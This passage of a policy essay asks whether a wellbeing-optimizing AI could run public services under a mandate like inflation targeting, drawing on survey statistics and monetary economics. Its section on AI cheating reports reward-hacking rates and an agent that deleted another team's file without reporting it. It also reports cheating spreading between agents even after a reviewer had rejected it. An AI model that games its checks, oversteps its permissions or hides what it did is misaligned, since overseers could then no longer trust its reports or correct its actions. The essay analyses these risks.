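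The official would also need protection from ministers. In each British government department, an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan is improper or poor value can refuse to carry it out until the minister gives a written instruction. The minister then becomes responsible, and the department normally publishes the instruction. If the official in charge of a wellbeing-optimizing AI had the same right, a minister who wanted the AI to favour certain towns would have to put the request in writing.

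## Whether wellbeing can serve as a mandate as inflation does

The Bank of England's governor must write an open letter when inflation strays too far from its target. To require similar letters about a wellbeing-optimizing AI, a legislature would first have to define what counts as missing the target. That takes a goal the public accepts, a number to aim for, and figures that arrive promptly and are hard to distort. Inflation meets these requirements imperfectly, and life satisfaction meets fewer of them.

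### The case for making wellbeing the goal

The economist Richard Layard argues that governments should aim directly at wellbeing. He reasons that people want money, health and freedom because these make their lives better, but need no further reason to want to enjoy life. Wellbeing therefore lets a government compare policies that otherwise have little in common, such as building a bypass and treating depression.

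Layard and his co-authors make the comparison using the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. A £1 million programme that raised the satisfaction of 500 people by 0.4 points for two years would produce 400 WELLBYs at £2,500 each. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance puts the value of a WELLBY at around £13,000, so the programme's benefits would be worth about five times its cost.

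Such calculations can change a government's priorities. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), Layard and four colleagues estimated that eliminating depression and anxiety would reduce misery in Britain by 20%, while eliminating poverty would reduce it by 5%. The comparison probably overstates the importance of mental health, because questions about depression and life satisfaction partly measure the same thing.

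Officials can use WELLBYs to advise ministers without any delegation. A measure used as a mandate must meet a higher standard, because legislators would use it to judge the delegate. The table uses British figures to compare inflation and life satisfaction for that purpose.

| | Inflation | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the goal | Wide, though people dispute how fast to reduce inflation and at whose expense | Wide for better lives, but not for whose lives or which survey question |
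| Agreed number | 2%, with misses on either side | None |
| Frequency | Monthly, about three weeks after the month ends | Quarterly, about five months after the quarter ends |
| Known effect of the instrument | Roughly known, with a delay of 18 to 24 months | Unknown for most changes to local services |
| Resistance to manipulation | Outsiders can check prices in shops | Outsiders can run their own surveys, but answers depend on how interviewers ask |

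### Four questions and no target

Wellbeing seems to have as much public support as low inflation, since nobody campaigns against it, but the agreement weakens once somebody has to choose a measure. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. It does not combine the answers into one index, because it designed the questions to measure different things. Someone who leaves a job to nurse a dying parent may feel less happy and more anxious, yet find life more worthwhile. A legislature that chose life satisfaction as the target would be taking a side on what a good life is.

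Choosing a number is harder still. Inflation can be too low as well as too high, but more life satisfaction is always better, so an AI told to raise it would have no level at which to stop. Parliament could set a minimum instead. According to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), average life satisfaction was 7.5 out of 10 in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.7 in the same quarter of 2019, so 7.7 would be a natural choice.

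But clinic hours and job-search support did not cause the fall. World Wellbeing Movement's *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026), by a group that campaigns for wellbeing policy, gives annual averages of 7.71 in 2019, 7.39 in 2021 and 7.51 in 2025. The whole range is about a third of a point, in years that included a pandemic and inflation of 11.1%, but a fall of 0.2 points is still large. Becoming unemployed lowers a person's rating by about 0.7 points on average, so more than a quarter of adults would need to have a loss that size for the national average to fall by 0.2. An AI that adjusted three local services could do very well and still miss the minimum, or do badly and still meet it because energy prices had fallen.

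### What a quarterly survey can detect

ONS's *Personal well-being in the UK QMI* (2025), a guide to the official wellbeing figures, puts the sample at about 20,000 people a quarter and 90,000 a year. The precision of an average depends on the number of answers:

standard error = standard deviation of individual answers ÷ √(number of answers)

The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from asking a sample instead of everyone. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier trial example, the standard error is 0.014 for a quarter and 0.007 for a year. For the change between two quarters it is 0.02, because both averages contain errors. The true figures are somewhat higher because the survey interviews several people in some households and weights their answers.

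If longer clinic hours raised satisfaction by 0.3 points for 2% of adults, the national average would rise by 0.006. If job-search support moved one adult in 200 from unemployment into work, which would be an extraordinary success, and each of them regained the full 0.7 points, the average would rise by 0.0035. Neither gain would be visible in the quarterly figures. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.006 would require about 1.7 million survey responses each quarter, and even then nobody could tell whether the clinics had caused it.

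Surveying the people the change affects makes the problem far easier. The table uses the same standard deviation and the same chance of finding the effect.

| Comparison | Share of adults affected | Effect on the average | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, before and after | 2% | 0.006 | 1,740,000 |
| Randomly chosen towns, with and without the change | 20% | 0.06 | 17,400 |
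| Randomly chosen service users, with and without the change | 100% | 0.3 | 700 |

If the affected share is ten times larger, a hundredth as many answers are enough. The figure for towns is a minimum, since neighbours tend to answer alike. But a government could today run a trial with a few hundred jobseekers in each group, which could show whether a weekly call from an adviser is better than a fortnightly one.

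Existing local figures are too imprecise to serve as a substitute. Britain has about 360 local authorities, so 90,000 answers a year gives about 250 per authority and a standard error of 0.13. ONS warns that these estimates are volatile and that falling response rates have made them more volatile. It stopped treating the wellbeing figures as fully accredited statistics in October 2024, though *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, May 2026* (2026) carries the accredited label again.

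An AI that adjusted services every day could learn very little from the quarterly survey. Its 20,000 answers come to about 220 a day for the whole country. The figures for January to March 2026 came out on 28 August. By then the AI would have made 240 rounds of changes, 150 of them after the quarter ended. The ONS also runs a smaller monthly survey, but with 2,500 answers its standard error would be 0.04.

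The AI would therefore have to rely on faster signals, such as waiting times, missed appointments and jobs found. Central banks similarly act on forecasts because inflation responds slowly. But economists have decades of data on how one interest rate relates to inflation, whereas nobody knows how much cutting waiting times would raise satisfaction in each town. Until trials had established that, the AI would in practice be pursuing shorter waits, and legislators might do better to write that goal into the mandate.

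### What life satisfaction implies for central banks

Economists have used life satisfaction to examine monetary policy. A central bank that accepts higher unemployment to reduce inflation needs some view of how much each matters, and life satisfaction surveys offer a way to estimate the public's view without asking people about the tradeoff directly.

*Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment* (Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald, 2000), a draft of a paper published in 2001, uses survey answers from 264,710 people in 12 European countries between 1975 and 1991. People rated their satisfaction with life on a four-point scale, without being asked how they felt about inflation or unemployment. The researchers removed the effect of personal characteristics, such as age and income, then compared the remaining variation in life satisfaction with each country's inflation and unemployment. They allowed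 for lasting differences between countries, shocks common to all of them in a given year, and each country's own trend.

An extra percentage point of unemployment lowered average satisfaction by 0.02, even after allowing for who had lost their jobs. Di Tella and colleagues interpret this as fear of unemployment. The 1% of people who became unemployed lost a further 0.33 each. An extra point of inflation lowered satisfaction by 0.014. So

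cost of unemployment ÷ cost of inflation = (0.02 + 0.01 × 0.33) ÷ 0.014 = 1.66

People would thus accept about 1.7 points more inflation to avoid one more point of unemployment, so the "misery index", which adds the two rates, gives unemployment too little weight.

Later studies agree that unemployment and inflation lower wellbeing, but not by how much. *Is Business Cycle Volatility Costly?* (Wolfers, 2003) found that unemployment did more harm than inflation, and that economic instability also lowered wellbeing. *Happiness, Contentment and Other Emotions for Central Banks* (Di Tella and MacCulloch, 2007) linked both unemployment and inflation to lower wellbeing among more than 600,000 Europeans. *The Happiness Trade-Off between Unemployment and Inflation* (Blanchflower, Bell and colleagues, 2014) used more than 1.2 million survey answers from 1975 onwards, including the years after the 2008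 crisis, and estimated that unemployment did more than five times as much harm as inflation. The ratio was higher during that recession, and it differed between countries and social groups.

The estimates also depend on statistical choices. The ratio from Di Tella and colleagues is 1.66 with separate trends for each country and 2.6 without them. Di Tella and colleagues did not try to prove that unemployment and inflation caused the changes in satisfaction. Both datasets end before the inflation of 2021 to 2023, so they provide little evidence of how people in countries used to stable prices react when inflation suddenly rises.

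The difference between 1.66 and 5 matters for policy. Suppose that reducing inflation by one point for a year would add 0.4 points to unemployment for a year. At a ratio of 1.66, the added unemployment does as much harm as 0.66 points of inflation, so the policy is worth it. At a ratio of 5, it does as much harm as two points of inflation, so the policy is not worth it.

In a central bank's loss function, with unemployment in place of output,

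loss = ½ × (inflation − target)² + ½ × w × (unemployment − normal unemployment)²

w is the harm from slightly more unemployment relative to the harm from slightly more inflation when both rates are one point too high. The surveys therefore suggest a w of either about 1.7 or more than 5. Blanchflower and colleagues contrast this with economist Michael Woodford's calculation that output should have a weight of only about 0.1, in a theory where inflation does harm by distorting prices. A point of unemployment usually goes with about two points of lost output, so Woodford's figure is equivalent to a w of roughly 0.4.

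Copying the survey weights into a central bank's instructions would be a mistake, because in Barro and Gordon's model they would increase the inflation bias. With the same conversion and the earlier assumption that society wants output 4% above normal, a ratio of 1.66 produces an inflation bias of about 1.7% and a ratio of 5 produces one of 5%, with no gain in employment in either case. The more the public cares about unemployment, the stronger Rogoff's case for a central banker who cares about it less. Di Tella and colleagues also accept that inflation cannot permanently raise employment, and suggest using their estimates to decide how quickly to bring inflation down.

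Ministers could use the research this way when they restate the Bank of England's mandate each year. Wellbeing data would help elected politicians choose the goals, and the Bank's officials would still answer for inflation, which outsiders can monitor, as Tucker requires.

### Whose satisfaction counts

A rising average could hide losses like those critics of central banks object to. Suppose closing one clinic early lowers wellbeing by 0.1 points for each of 1,000 people, while the extra hours elsewhere raise it by 0.06 points for each of 2,000 people. The total rises by 20 points, so the AI makes the change. If ten such changes affect the same 1,000 people, each loses one point, more than people typically lose by becoming unemployed.

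A legislature could instead tell the AI to reduce the number of people with low scores. The World Wellbeing Movement draws a "happiness poverty line" at 5 out of 10, and about one British adult in eight is at or below it. This target would protect people who are badly off from being made worse off for the sake of small gains to the comfortable, but it creates another distortion, because raising someone from 5 to 6 would count as a success while raising someone from 1 to 4 would not.

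Some people would not count under either rule. The official survey covers people aged 16 and over in private households, so it leaves out children and residents of care homes, prisons and homeless hostels. It also doesn't allow anyone to answer for someone else, which excludes people with severe dementia even if they live at home. Many of these people depend heavily on public services, but an AI with this average as its goal would have no reason to keep a children's clinic open, except for the effect on parents.

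One attraction of measuring life satisfaction is that people judge their lives by their own idea of a good life. The ONS counts this as a main benefit, since older measures relied on experts' assumptions about what mattered. The economist Amartya Sen's reply to this kind of argument was that people in lasting hardship learn to expect little. A disabled man who has stopped hoping for a job may rate his life at 7, while a recent graduate who cannot find one may rate hers at 4. An AI that followed the scores would help the graduate. It might also learn that cutting a service barely lowers the average score in the long run if people resign themselves to the loss.

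### When the indicator becomes a target

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, two economists who helped to establish research on happiness, argue in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008) that governments should not try to maximise a nation's total happiness through direct intervention. One of their reasons is that a government judged by a happiness index would want to manipulate it. Stutzer adds that citizens may stop answering truthfully. If residents learned that a low score brought longer clinic hours, some would report a 4 when they felt like a 6, and the towns with the best organised residents would get the most extra hours.

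A government could raise the average wellbeing rating without falsifying any answers. ONS finds that people seem to give higher ratings by telephone than face to face, so moving more interviews to the telephone would raise the average. Question order also affects ratings. The economist Angus Deaton found that asking Americans about politics just beforehand lowered their life ratings by about 0.6 points on a ten-point ladder, a hundred times the effect of the clinic programme above.

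Governments have manipulated inflation figures too. From 2007 Argentina's government interfered with its statistics agency, which then reported inflation of about 10% while private economists estimated more than 20%. Outsiders caught the deception by collecting prices themselves. Independent pollsters could check life satisfaction the same way, but they would need very large samples to expose a false gain of a few hundredths of a point. Their results could also differ from the official figure simply because they had asked in a different way.

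*Political economy of happiness* (2022) proposes competition between parties as the safeguard, with happiness research as one input to ordinary democratic debate. An opposition party has a strong incentive to expose a doctored index, but it would be less likely to notice services gradually shifting towards people who answer surveys, because every figure would be accurate.

Frey and Stutzer's other objection would apply even if nobody could cheat. They argue that a government that maximises an index reduces citizens to "metric stations" that supply readings but have no say in how the government responds.

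Frey and Stutzer instead want researchers to improve the processes through which people express their preferences. Their studies of Switzerland found that people reported more satisfaction in cantons with more direct democracy, and that foreign residents, who could not vote, benefited less. If people value having a say as well as the results, an AI could improve every service it ran and still lower wellbeing by taking the decisions away from them.

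Layard's supporters can reply that elected politicians would choose the goal and could withdraw it, as they can with inflation. This reply is weaker for wellbeing because wellbeing covers much more than inflation does. A citizen who disagrees with the Bank of England about inflation can still argue with ministers about clinics, but a delegate that pursued wellbeing in general could claim authority over almost any question.

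### How often AI systems cheat

An AI might also raise its score in unintended ways, by satisfying the check on a task without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models do it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

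The test covers 25 scenarios in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and can cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. An AI that shortened a clinic's queue by cancelling appointments that patients still needed would make much the same mistake.

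Each rate is an average over these scenarios, so it does not predict how often a model would cheat while running public services for years. The estimates are also imprecise, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of 1.2% to 7.8%. If the rates did carry over to a system that made 900 changes a day, the best model would cheat about seven times a day and the worst about 565 times.

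The wording of the goal also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. An order to raise a survey average resembles that instruction because it specifies the check but not its purpose.

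Cheating also spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated as well, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If a separate agent ran each town's services and all the agents shared a record of what had worked, one successful trick could spread to every town. An auditor who caught the trick would have to delete it from the record as well as reverse it.

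### Whether there is a promise to break

Even a perfect measure of wellbeing would not show that politicians should give up control. Kydland and Prescott's argument for independence depends on a temptation to break promises, and most of the AI's decisions involve little of that. Politicians may also have an electoral reason to raise wellbeing themselves. Using British data from 1996 to 2025, the World Wellbeing Movement finds that when average life satisfaction is one standard deviation higher (about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale), the governing party's share of the vote is about 4.5 percentage points higher. The link may not be causal, since good times may make people both more satisfied and more willing to vote for the government. But politicians who believe it is causal don't need an independent body to make wellbeing a priority.

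Spending on prevention is the best candidate for an exception, because the costs come years before the benefits. Suppose a programme of health checks costs £10 million in the year it runs and saves £15 million of hospital treatment ten years later. Ministers count this year's money in full and anything later at half its value. When they plan next year's budget, the programme seems to cost £5 million and save £7.5 million, so they promise to start it. When next year comes, it costs the full £10 million and still seems to save £7.5 million, so they put it off another year.

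England's Sure Start centres, which offered health advice, childcare and parenting support to families with young children, followed a similar timetable. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that the centres increased hospital admissions among one-year-olds but later prevented about 13,000 admissions a year among children aged 11 to 15. The government had cut the programme's funding by about two-thirds by 2018, before most of those benefits were known. Many other budgets shrank in the same years, so the cuts do not prove that ministers were neglecting the future.

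This is time inconsistency of a kind, since ministers abandon a plan that they sincerely made. But with inflation the harm comes from firms and workers foreseeing the broken promise, whereas delaying the health checks does harm even if nobody foresees it. The way England funds health care is a closer parallel to the houses on the flood plain. Councils pay for much of the country's preventive work, while the National Health Service pays for hospital treatment. A council that knows the hospitals will treat everyone has less reason to spend its own money on keeping people well. The government could strengthen that reason by threatening to leave the sick untreated, but nobody would believe the threat or want it carried out. Making the same body pay for both would work better.

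Giving the money to a wellbeing-optimizing AI would not by itself end the impatience. An AI whose score depended on next year's survey would cut the health checks sooner than a minister would, because their benefits would never appear in its score. A legislature could score it on a forecast of life satisfaction ten years ahead, but overseers would then judge the AI by a prediction instead of by people's survey answers. It would be simpler for the legislature to reserve a fixed share of the budget for prevention and let the AI decide only how to spend it.
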